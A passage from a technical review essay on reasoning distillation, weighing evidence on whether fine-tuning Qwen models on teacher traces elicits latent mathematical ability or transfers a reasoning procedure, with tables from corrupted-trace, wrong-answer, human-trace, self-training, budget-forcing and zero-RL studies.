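| 67% of steps deleted | 26.7 | 84.2 | 53.5 | below start |
| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 79.2 | 49.5 | below start |
| 67% of steps replaced from other traces | 20.0 | 81.8 | 52.0 | below start |
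| All steps replaced from other traces | 10.0 | 77.0 | 44.5 | below start |

(The paper's own table gives the starting model's average as 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2, which is also the figure in the paper's text. The last column uses 54.2.)

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. Their best evidence comes from the shuffled traces. The student trained on fully shuffled traces wrote about 18,000 tokens per AIME question, compared with 13,000 for the student trained on intact ones, and it used more reflection phrases. Over 92% of its answers began with a phrase like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. So writing at length and using the vocabulary of careful reasoning are not enough for a student to reason well. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that R1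 was a better teacher than Gemini because it wrote more, and against LIMO's scoring formula, which counts such words.

They also trained the same starting model on short, conventional solutions from NuminaMath, apparently to the same questions, and its average fell to 43.8%. The student trained on QwQ-Preview's wrong traces scored 19 points higher. This is a fairer test than LIMO's comparison with NuminaMath because both training sets have the same number of examples.

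### How far the contrast holds

"Structure, not content" is too strong, though. Training on wrong answers lost 3.2 points, about a quarter of the roughly 12-point gain, but even that loss may be noise. Removing 20% of the reflection phrases gave a lower average (62.3%) than removing half of them (65.9%) or all of them (63.0%), which makes little sense as a real effect. With one student per alteration, differences of about three points don't mean much.

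The contrast also depends on the amount of damage. With a third of the steps altered, the students averaged 62.3% after shuffling or deletion and 63.7% after insertion, about the same as with wrong answers. The large losses appear when two-thirds of the steps are altered. Changes to content can also cause a large loss, since replacing every digit destroyed the student's ability almost completely.

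The digit frequencies explain that sharp drop. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so after 70% replacement about 37% of positions still hold the original digit, and each wrong digit appears in about 7%. The original is still about five times as common as any other digit. After 100% replacement it is no more common than the other nine, and the student learns to write random numbers. The 70% result shows that a student can learn from noisy arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic is irrelevant.

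Shuffling has a different problem. It can teach the student to guess, because shuffled traces often state results before working them out. The low scores may partly reflect this learned guessing, rather than a lack of good reasoning habits. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes using the same effect on purpose. It has GPT-4o rewrite a trace so that each intermediate conclusion comes before its working. People can still read the rewritten trace, but it should be less useful for training a rival model.

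When Li and colleagues published the study at a conference in November 2025, they dropped "Structure, not content, is what matters!" from the title. They still call structure critical in the new abstract, but their claim that training on incorrect content "still leads to significant performance gains" is milder and fits the table better.

### Wrong answers, and what they leave intact

Later work supports the finding about wrong answers. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 mathematics questions 16 times each with its long "thinking" mode off, producing 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They trained four students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on each set separately, using two training losses. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the students trained on wrong answers kept 94.7% of the gain.

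With the usual loss, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 19.1% to 42.8% when trained on correct traces and to 43.2% when trained on wrong ones. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain from wrong traces was about 79% of the gain from correct ones. These traces averaged only 1,337 tokens, but the result for Qwen3-4B-Base was similar when the teacher wrote long traces in thinking mode (46.5% for correct, 44.4% for wrong).

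Yu and colleagues then tested students on their training questions. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of these before training and 34.6% after training on wrong answers to them, whereas simply memorizing those answers would have lowered its score.

The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student either. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter student averaged 50.3% after training only on wrong traces from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, compared with 53.5% after training only on correct ones.

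But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are nearly correct, so their conclusion applies mainly to local errors. In one example, the teacher correctly simplifies a long product but starts counting from 2 instead of 1. Traces with correct answers can also contain invalid reasoning. In a controlled study of school-level arithmetic problems, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that the share of correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% to 31.6% as the problems required deeper reasoning. Sorting traces by final answer is therefore a crude way to sort them by content.

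Replacing digits with random ones has a similar limitation. It spoils the arithmetic but leaves the words and the algebra, so the student still trains on text that includes the theorem the teacher chose and the substitution it tried. Choosing these is often the hard part of a competition problem, and none of the content changes by Li and colleagues removes them from the traces.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained each student only on questions that it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts: 444 questions for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. The teacher, again the smaller Qwen3-4B, generated enough traces per question to match the size of the main dataset. The students improved nearly as much as students trained on 3,000 random questions. Traces for problems that a student already solves can't contain much mathematics that it lacks, so this result is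 better evidence than the corrupted-digit experiment that most of the gain didn't come from new knowledge.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also found in *Shape of Thought* that training on traces with wrong answers can help, but not equally on every task. One task was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Three small models that had scored near zero on it reached 16% to 21% after training on wrong traces and 34% to 38% after training on correct ones. Correct content seems to matter a lot when a model can barely do the task before training.

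Chandra and colleagues also offer a rival explanation, that traces by other language models work well because they are close to what the student would write itself. In support, they report that students trained on a language model's paraphrases of human solutions did better than students trained on the originals. This closeness could explain, without any appeal to structure, why wrong traces beat correct human solutions. It could also explain part of the damage from shuffling, since text in a random order is harder to predict. Under either explanation, though, the facts in the traces contribute less than one might assume.

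A student can also copy a way of reasoning without the knowledge to use it well. In medicine, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on a stronger teacher's traces improved a student's answers, but errors in the steps where it proposed diagnoses rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) similarly found that training small question-answering models on incorrect traces paired with correct answers gave final answers at least as good as those from correct traces, but worse intermediate steps. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that the student has learned to reason soundly.

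### Whether it holds at a thousand examples

The smallest set that Li and colleagues altered had 4,618 traces, more than four times the size of s1K. The main comparison by Yu and colleagues used over 20,000 traces on each side. The evidence from smaller sets is only about wrong answers.

About half the solutions in s1K are wrong. *Hint Tuning* also tested training on wrong solutions, comparing a student trained on all of a thousand traces with one trained on only the 421 correct ones. The first scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and the second 43.3%. On HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, they scored 53.3% and 33.3%. But the larger set had more than twice as many examples, and filtering removed many of the longest traces. Both students were also already reasoning models before this training.

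Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct traces and reached 20.4%. Adding 2,560 wrong traces raised this to 26.4%, so wrong traces helped when correct ones were scarce, though the combined set had over 3,000 traces. Chandra and colleagues used only 594 wrong traces for school mathematics and 354 for programming, and small student models did better when trained on these than on human solutions.

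So the result for wrong answers probably carries over to a thousand examples, but the results for digits and shuffled steps may not carry over as well. A student needs data to average out random errors, so a thousand traces with 70% of their digits replaced could do noticeably worse than 4,618. Training on s1K with the same alterations would settle this and take little compute.

### Whether learning a procedure counts as elicitation

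The argument for elicitation goes roughly as follows. The student improves even when many facts in the traces are false, and even on traces for problems it could already solve. It must therefore be using mathematics it knew beforehand, and fine-tuning only taught it to use this knowledge at length. Li and colleagues add that they could get similar scores by training fewer than 5% of the parameters, using a method called LoRA that earlier work had found poor at teaching knowledge. (For a 32-billion-parameter model, though, 5% is still 1.6 billion parameters, which leaves plenty of room for new knowledge.)

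Results from repeated sampling also support the argument. Li and colleagues report that a fine-tuned student solves about as many OlympiadBench problems in one attempt as its starting model solves in 2 to 16 attempts with a perfect checker picking the best answer. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 19.1% with one attempt and 62.8% with sixteen. Training on correct traces raised the single-attempt score by 24 points, to 42.8%, but the sixteen-attempt score by only 7, to 69.6%, so the model could already produce most of the answers before training.

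The reply is that the structure came from the teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) points out that this training rewarded correct solutions and ignored the content of the traces. With no written examples of these habits to copy, the model had to find by trial and error which ones led to right answers. Li and colleagues describe existing ways of producing such models as expensive to replicate or closed. The s1 student acquired its habits in seven GPU-hours of training because another model had already found them. Calling this "elicitation" because the habits contain no theorems leaves out the expensive search that produced them.

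The habits also differ between teachers. Li and colleagues trained students on 17,000 examples each. The student trained on R1's traces scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, and the one trained on QwQ-Preview's scored 33.3%, a gap much like the one between Bespoke-Stratos and Sky-T1. If both teachers passed on mostly procedure, R1's procedure seems to have been better, and learning it did more than activate an ability the student already had.

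The disagreement is partly about whether the starting model already had the procedure. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that this varies between models. On Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B often checked its work and backtracked without special training, while Llama-3.2-3B rarely did. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

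Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours before the reinforcement learning, and it matched Qwen. Examples with wrong solutions worked as well as those with correct ones, but placeholder text of the same length didn't help. The examples therefore seem to have supplied Llama with the procedure, whereas they would mostly have strengthened habits Qwen already had.

The student in s1 and LIMO is also a Qwen model, but its ordinary answers show little of this behaviour. Li and colleagues counted at most 0.01 reflection phrases per answer before training and over a hundred per AIME answer afterwards. Li and Liu's test is whether a model can produce something in a practical number of attempts. Before training, the model could surely have produced a single check now and then, but it would almost never have produced a 13,000-token trace with a hundred checks, each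 in a sensible place. By this test, one can therefore say that the fine-tune elicited the individual steps but created the trace as a whole.

More experiments of this kind won't settle that choice of words. It is still useful to distinguish transferring a procedure from transferring mathematical knowledge, and the evidence on that question is reasonably good. For students that already have a fair amount of mathematical knowledge, most of the gain seems to come from the procedure. The source of the traces therefore may not need more mathematical knowledge than the student, but the student still needs to get the procedure from somewhere.

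## Training data made without a stronger reasoning model

If a student model mainly needs to learn a procedure, it could in principle do so without a stronger reasoning model. The training traces could come from people, who check their work and change approach when they are stuck, or from an ordinary language model, which will imitate this when asked. They could also come from the student's own better attempts. Training on a small set of these traces is the most direct control for the teacher confound, because it removes the stronger teacher without adding more examples.

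### Twenty traces from QwQ-32B-Preview

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest experiment of this kind. The team first tested how few traces from a reasoning model would be enough to teach reasoning. They took 50 problems, mostly between AIME and national olympiad level, from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. QwQ-32B-Preview answered each problem 512 times, and the team kept one correct solution per problem, averaging about 3,500 tokens. The student was Qwen2.5-32B, the pretrained base of the model that s1 and LIMO fine-tuned.

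The test had 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT contests. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, so the scores are much steadier than those from a single run on 30 questions. After 50 passes over 20 traces, the student solved 17.1% of the problems on average, compared with 11.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. That model is more than twice as large as the student, and Alibaba had tuned it for mathematics but not for long reasoning. When each model's most common answer counted as its final one, the student scored 27.7% and the larger model 16.1%.

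Du and colleagues say a model has entered "reasoning mode" if it clearly beats that larger model after a small amount of training. This is a threshold on a test score, so it doesn't show how the student reasons. The student's own starting score is a more useful comparison for the teacher confound. The closest figure in their results is 5.4%, the untrained student's score with the same 20 traces in its prompt. Fine-tuning on those traces roughly tripled that score.

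Twenty traces can't hold much mathematics. They total about 70,000 tokens, or 1.5% of the tokens in s1K. At the invented rate of 0.1 new bits per token used earlier for s1K, they would carry 7,000 bits, less than a kilobyte.

The team's other experiments support the same conclusion. The student scored 19.3% after training on 50 QwQ-Preview traces, each for a different problem. It scored 21.2% with each of three other sets of 50 traces: five solutions to each of ten problems, solutions to easy problems that QwQ-Preview solved at least 70% of the time, and traces with wrong answers. Solutions to ten problems could hardly teach the mathematics behind 256 contest problems, so the student must already have known most of what it needed.

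### People and an ordinary model as writers

The first model used in place of a reasoning teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The team first prompted it to think aloud, doubt itself, try several approaches and check its final answer. A second prompt added the 20 QwQ-Preview traces as examples, so a reasoning model had some influence on the resulting traces. The model answered each of the 50 problems 1,024 times per prompt, and the team kept correct solutions of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

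Du and colleagues then had the same model revise the solutions from the second prompt. In one version, they asked for at least three to five moments of checking. In another, they asked for the same and provided the QwQ-Preview traces as a template. In a third, the model merged a wrong attempt into a correct solution, so that the text would show mistakes being made, noticed and corrected.

The team also asked volunteers to solve the 50 problems. All were former competition solvers who had become students, professors or engineers. The volunteers' solutions went through four versions:

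1. The volunteers wrote down their thinking in great detail, with instructions not to copy the style of models such as DeepSeek-R1.
2. The team divided the solutions into marked phases, with headings such as "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach".
3. They added a section near the start that tried special cases or a much simpler version of the problem.
4. They reordered the steps to follow the order in which someone might discover them. People usually write up a solution after finding it, and often state a conclusion before the steps that led to it.

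Finally, a language model edited the fourth version using the first two revision prompts. The table gives the student's scores after training on each source.

| Source of traces | Examples | Average tokens | Pass@1 | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, told to think aloud | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| Same, with QwQ-Preview examples in the prompt | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
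| Revised to add checks | 4,953 | 1,384 | 12.1 | 15.6 |
| Revised with QwQ-Preview traces as a template | 4,953 | 1,345 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
| Revised to include a wrong attempt | 4,953 | 1,406 | 11.1 | 15.2 |
| People, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| People, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| People, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| People, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Version 4, edited to add checks | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8 | 18.0 |
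| Version 4, edited with QwQ-Preview traces as a template | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0 | 15.6 |

None of the substitutes came close to QwQ-Preview. The larger sets from the ordinary model contained about 35 times as much text as the 50 QwQ-Preview traces, yet the student only matched Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. Adding checking steps to these sets made no difference. Training on the human solutions did no better than putting 20 QwQ-Preview traces in the prompt. The team's three rounds of improvement didn't raise the score.

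### Why the substitutes fell short

Du and colleagues suggest that the volunteers' solutions varied too much in style because several people wrote them, and that 50 examples may be too few for a student model to find the common pattern. A language model writes more uniformly. The explanation has some support, since the score rose from 4.5% to 10.0% after a model rewrote the solutions, even though the rewrite cut more than half the text.

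But uniformity can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary model's traces were also uniform, and the student trained on them still finished seven points behind. The team calls the checks in those traces superficial and says QwQ-Preview's traces have a consistent underlying structure. In the abstract they refer to "certain latent qualities" that are hard to replicate, which amounts to saying that they don't know what the difference is.

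Length explains at most some of the gap. The ordinary model's traces were about a third as long as QwQ-Preview's, but the human solutions were nearly as long and did worse. A set of QwQ-Preview traces averaging 2,421 tokens, shorter than any of the four human versions, still gave 19.7%. Correctness isn't enough either. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, a 2025 study, tested this on question answering with four small student models. Traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts were always correct but were among the worst training data. DeepSeek-R1's traces were the best for three of the four students.

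The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the volunteers. Du and colleagues tried several learning rates and numbers of training steps on the 50 QwQ-Preview traces, then used the best setting for every source. They scored these trials on the same 256 problems as the final results. The learning rate had a large effect. The QwQ-Preview traces gave only 6.5% with a rate ten times higher than the chosen one, and 8.5% with a rate ten times lower. Human prose may need a different setting, which could explain some of the 14-point gap between QwQ-Preview and the volunteers.

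The majority votes suggest that the human solutions made the student's answers erratic without removing its mathematical ability. After training on the first version of those solutions, its most common answer was right on 39 of the 256 problems, compared with 38 after training on the ordinary model's first set. But its average accuracy was 5.5%, equivalent to solving only 14 problems every time, so it was right in at most about 36% of attempts at those 39 problems. The student trained on the ordinary model's traces could have been right in up to 83% of attempts at its 38. The student trained on human solutions may have made mistakes partway through long solutions or failed to finish them, but the team doesn't report which.

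QwQ-Preview also comes from the same developer as the student and is the same size, so its way of writing may be unusually easy for a Qwen model to learn. This fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that students learned more from a model's paraphrases of human solutions than from the originals. A test with an equally strong reasoning model from another developer could separate the effect of QwQ-Preview's reasoning skill from the effect of its resemblance to the student.

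These results support both explanations. The twenty-trace result is hard to explain unless the student model had already learned the mathematics. But if any clear demonstration of careful reasoning could activate that knowledge, the volunteers' and the ordinary model's solutions should have worked too. Something in QwQ-Preview's traces mattered, whether it was better reasoning, a more learnable style, or both.

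A rough split of the gain is possible because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the tuned version of the student, so its traces are close to being the student's own. If we take the 5.4% as the student's starting score, the earlier formula gives

$$19.3 - 5.4 = (12.3 - 5.4) + (19.3 - 12.3) = 6.9 + 7.0.$$

About half of the gain therefore came without a reasoning model as teacher. This estimate is crude because the datasets differ in size and the starting score comes from a prompt with 20 examples. Alibaba had also instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but not the raw student. The s1 student began with that tuning, so a larger share of its gain may have come from its reasoning teacher.

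### The student's own traces

The standard way to train a model on its own reasoning goes back to *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022). It needs questions with known answers but no worked solutions. The model writes out its reasoning after being prompted with a few examples, and the procedure keeps the attempts that reach the right answer. For the questions it got wrong, the model gets the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The model then trains on both kinds of reasoning, and the process repeats.

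Without the hints, this is a simple case of the reweighting described by Li and Liu. With $p_0$ again for the model's original distribution and $p(x)$ for its chance of a correct answer to question $x$, the kept traces follow

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{p(x)}.$$

Every kept trace is one the model could already produce, a limit that *STaR* acknowledges. The first round needs a model that does better than chance, and GPT-2 couldn't get started even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, the model often guesses the right answer, so the loop keeps bad reasoning.

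The method is still used. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) applies a similar loop to small Gemma and Llama models. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main baseline and notes that the loop often makes a model's confidence less reliable. But keeping correct answers doesn't select for long traces or for checking, so the method by itself is a poor way to produce data like s1K.

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) built longer traces from the student's own attempts. They sampled five answers per problem from the student and joined up to three wrong ones to a final correct one. After each attempt they inserted a passage that checked the answer and judged it right or wrong. They excluded the wrong attempts from the training loss, so the student learned to write the checks and the correct solution but not the mistakes. They compared 3,111 of these traces with an equal number from QwQ-32B-Preview.

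| Training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 16.7 | 35.6 |
| Original solutions from the MATH dataset | 58.0 | 6.7 | 42.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview's traces | 80.2 | 16.7 | 58.4 |
| Own attempts with checks | 81.6 | 23.3 | 59.3 |

This result supports elicitation more strongly than any other from the experiments with self-generated traces. The student gained as much from its own attempts as from a reasoning model's traces, and so did Qwen2-7B-Instruct (42.4% and 42.0%). The third student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gained almost nothing from its own attempts and about three points from QwQ-Preview's traces.

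However, the student didn't write the checks. Ma and colleagues got them by prompting "existing LLMs", which they don't name in their description of the method, and used another model as a judge to remove bad ones. They also designed the sequence of attempts and checks, so people supplied much of the procedure.

The gains may not involve much long reasoning either. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model averages 59.9%, about the same as both students, so each set of traces may have done little more than ordinary instruction tuning does. On AIME 2024, QwQ-Preview's traces produced no gain, so the student's own traces had hardly any teacher effect to match.

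An ordinary model can also write long traces for other models. In *BOLT*, Pang, Dong and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with ten examples of long reasoning they had constructed. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on the resulting traces, trained them further online, and report impressive performance on MATH500 and on tests of general assistance and logic. These results are more encouraging than those from prompting Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, perhaps because the Llama model is more than twice as large. But the online training makes it hard to tell how much the traces contributed, and the smaller students still had a much larger teacher.

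Two studies from 2026 trained models that could already reason at length. In *π²* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was trained on its own reasoning traces for questions about long documents. At low reasoning effort, its average score rose from 38.0% to 42.4%, close to the 42.2% it reached with traces from larger teachers. At high effort, its own traces brought no improvement. According to the paper, this is because its own traces, unlike the larger teacher's, contained no patterns of thinking that were new to the model at high effort.

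In the other study, *Hint Tuning*, training a model on its own traces for the s1K questions worked better than training it on DeepSeek-R1's. But both sets of traces lowered the model's AIME 2025 score, from 73.3% before training to 50.0% with its own traces and 43.3% with R1's. The study aimed to shorten the model's reasoning, and the training traces had been cut for that purpose. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a model first learns to reason at length.

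As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that matches s1 or LIMO in everything except the teacher. It would train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about a thousand of its own long traces for the same questions, and compare the result with the published student. (LIMO's first version included traces from self-distilled variants of the starting model, but mixed them with traces from reasoning models.)

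Du and colleagues' results suggest why this experiment is difficult. When they told Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to think aloud, only 2,499 of its 51,200 responses were correct and within the required length. Those averaged 1,162 tokens, compared with about 5,000 for Gemini's traces in s1K. The model would have to learn to write longer traces, through repeated rounds of selection or reinforcement learning, before it could supply a thousand comparable ones.

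### Prompting for long reasoning

Prompting is a stricter test of elicitation because the model's weights don't change. Du and colleagues put the 20 QwQ-Preview traces in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's prompt, and it scored 9.6%, well below the 17.1% that the raw model reached after training on them. If seeing good reasoning were enough to activate the ability, the prompt should have done better. However, the 20 traces take up about 70,000 tokens, and the models may have struggled with the length alone.

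A model can also be given the opening of a reasoning trace for the problem it has to solve. *Hint Tuning* tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary model, using traces from the reasoning version of the same model. The ordinary model solved 36% to 50% of recent contest problems without help, and another 23% to 33% with a short opening. The paper takes this as a sign of latent capabilities.

That reading has two problems. The opening may contain the key idea, in which case the reasoning model has done the hard part. The procedure also lengthens the opening step by step and counts a problem as solved if any length leads to the right answer, which allows many attempts at each problem. For 68% to 75% of problems, success at one length didn't guarantee success at the next, which suggests luck played a large part.

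Experiments that change a model's internal activations provide better evidence for elicitation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, found that a small set of activations in the last few layers largely controls how long a model's answers are and how often it reflects on them. Amplifying these activations and adding "wait" tokens increased reflection and accuracy without any training. At least part of what a model needs for long reasoning must therefore be present before fine-tuning, although someone still has to find which activations to amplify.

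### Capping length and appending "Wait"

Budget forcing also leaves the weights unchanged, and it can be tried on a model that was never trained on a teacher's traces. Muennighoff and colleagues presented it as part of s1's success because accuracy rose as they let the model think for longer. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) tested the method's two parts, the cap on length and the added "Wait", separately on AIME 2024. The tests covered s1, its starting model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and three other models.

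The cap produced a rising curve for every model on which he could enforce it, including the starting model. A simple formula explains why. Let $L_i$ be the number of tokens a model needs to get question $i$ right, or infinity if it never does. If we ignore lucky guesses, its accuracy on $n$ questions with a cap of $c$ tokens is

$$A(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[L_i \le c].$$

This can only rise as $c$ grows, whether the model is good or bad, and it can't exceed the model's accuracy without a cap. Wu therefore argues that most of s1's scaling curve reflects accuracy lost by cutting answers short. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's curve looks similar, but it rises because the model learned to think for longer during reinforcement learning and became more accurate.

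The s1 fine-tune did make the model less sensitive to a cap on output length. It could still give correct answers with a third of its usual output, while the starting model began to lose correct answers once the cap was about 100 tokens below what it needed. Wu's explanation is that models trained on long traces often reach the answer early and then continue with redundant checking.

Forcing a model to answer early can help when it would otherwise reach its token limit before finishing. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that, with a total limit of 4,216 tokens, this raised a model's accuracy from 0.6% to 9.4%. Unfinished responses counted as wrong, and forcing an answer let the model use the partial work it had already done.

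Appending "Wait" is the part that could raise accuracy above the model's normal level. For s1, Wu found that accuracy stayed fairly steady through the first few additions, rose at the fourth, fell at the fifth and fluctuated after that. Before the fourth, results changed on only two questions, and the model solved only one of them with one "Wait" and only the other with two. The rise from 50% to 57% that Muennighoff and colleagues report is also a difference of two questions, so the choice of when to stop adding "Wait" could account for it.

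Later tests on other reasoning models were no more favourable. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forced continuation raised the average length from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens while accuracy fell steadily. The extra text often overwrote useful partial work. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with STaR got worse with every increase in the number of continuations. A version trained to make steady progress as it thinks held up better through six continuations, then dipped at eight.

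Adding "Wait" barely raised the score of s1's starting model. Over three runs, Wu measured 13.3% with no "Wait", 14.4% with one and 15.6% with two, a gain of one correct answer out of 90 each time. About 86% of the model's answers stayed the same after the first "Wait". By comparison, fine-tuning on s1K raised the model's score by seven questions out of 30 in the original evaluation.

This makes it unlikely that the starting model already reasoned well but stopped too soon. The test is limited, though, because Wu added "Wait" only twice, and did so after the model had finished a short answer, whereas s1 receives it in the middle of its thinking. A model that has just given an answer may be more likely to justify it than to start again.

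## Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling from the same base model

Neither prompting nor an added "Wait" shows how far a model could get by training without a teacher. Reinforcement learning is a better test. In zero-RL, developers apply it directly to a pretrained model and never show the model a worked solution. The model answers each training question several times, a program compares the final answers with an answer key, and training makes the correct attempts more probable. In GRPO, a common version of the method, attempt $i$ gets the weight

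$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same question. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero and the question teaches the model nothing. Zero-RL therefore works mainly on questions that the model already solves now and then.

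A zero-RL model's score is a lower bound on what its base model can reach without a teacher, because a better training recipe might have produced a higher score.

### 920 answers from R1 against three zero-RL models

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared three zero-RL models with a distilled student built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They avoided the Instruct version used for s1 and LIMO because Instruct models have typically had some reinforcement learning already. They trained the student on DeepSeek-R1's answers to all 920 AIME questions from 1983 to 2023, with one answer per question. R1 got 85.4% of the questions right, and they kept its wrong answers in the training data.

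Other groups had released the three zero-RL models (SimpleRL-32B, ORZ-32B and DAPO-32B). Hu and colleagues tested all five models with the same software and averaged the results over 32 runs for AIME and HMMT and over 8 runs for the other tests.

| | Base | SimpleRL | ORZ | DAPO | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | – | 8,000 | 57,000 | 17,000 | 920 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 27.3 | 41.9 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
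| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 50.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 13.8 | 34.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 48.4 | 57.7 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| MATH500 | 70.1 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 68.0 | 93.8 |
| Tokens per answer, AIME 2024 | 1,148 | 1,182 | 10,174 | 7,916 | 13,975 |
| Tokens per answer, AIME 2025 | 1,088 | 1,298 | 9,522 | 6,610 | 15,034 |

The distilled student did best on every test. An average over 32 runs has a standard deviation of about one point, by the earlier rough estimate, so variation between runs doesn't explain its leads on AIME and HMMT. It also wrote the longest answers to the contest questions, though it averaged only 4,239 tokens per MATH500 problem.

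The published version of the study, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), has a more modest title than the preprint but the same main scores. In it, a student trained on only 100 of the R1 answers still beats all three zero-RL models on AIME 2025. Like the preprint, it gives the full student's AIME 2025 score as 50.0% in the main table and 52.9% in a later one. The 50.0% figure is probably right, because the comparison of teachers repeats it and a rerun at a lower sampling temperature gave 49.2%.

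The base model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Hu and colleagues measured 16.8% on AIME 2024 with the bare question but 5.8% with the prompt format they used for the student. A pretrained model has had little training in following instructions, and part of any fine-tune's gain may come from providing it. The table uses the base model's best format, so its estimate of the gain is conservative.

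### How much of the gain needs a teacher

Let $A_0(B)$ be the best accuracy that the base model $B$ could reach by any training without a teacher, and $A_{\mathrm{RL}}(B)$ the accuracy of a zero-RL model built on it. Since $A_{\mathrm{RL}}(B)$ can't exceed $A_0(B)$,

$$A(Q,T,B) - A_0(B) \le A(Q,T,B) - A_{\mathrm{RL}}(B).$$

The student therefore needed a teacher for at most its lead over the best zero-RL model. On AIME 2024, the student scores 44.4 points above the base model and 10.6 above DAPO, so it needed R1 for at most 24% of its gain. The limit is 40% on AIME 2025, 42% on HMMT and 9% on GPQA Diamond.

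This is good evidence that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model can improve a great deal without a teacher. But it doesn't show that the other 76% of the AIME 2024 gain was latent ability. Zero-RL models learn from answer keys, which the distilled student never saw, and these three trained on 9 to 62 times as many questions. Hu and colleagues estimate that zero-RL typically takes more than 64 GPUs for over 48 hours, while their student took at most 16 GPUs for under 3 hours. With at least 64 times as much computing, a model could learn some new mathematics during training. Some of the zero-RL training sets also included past AIME questions, as the student's did.

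On the other hand, the zero-RL scores may be well below what the base model could reach. They range from 27.3% to 50.6% on AIME 2024 for the same starting point, so the training recipe matters. Models can also learn bad habits from the reward. All the answers in DAPO's training set are whole numbers, and on one MATH500 question the DAPO model correctly worked out 3/56 but gave 3 as its final answer. This habit probably explains why it scores below its base model on MATH500. ORZ sometimes broke off mid-sentence and guessed, usually when its response was near the maximum length allowed in training.

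The limit also changes with the teacher. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues report students trained on answers from two other models:

| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7 | 64.6 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 11.8 | 3.8 |

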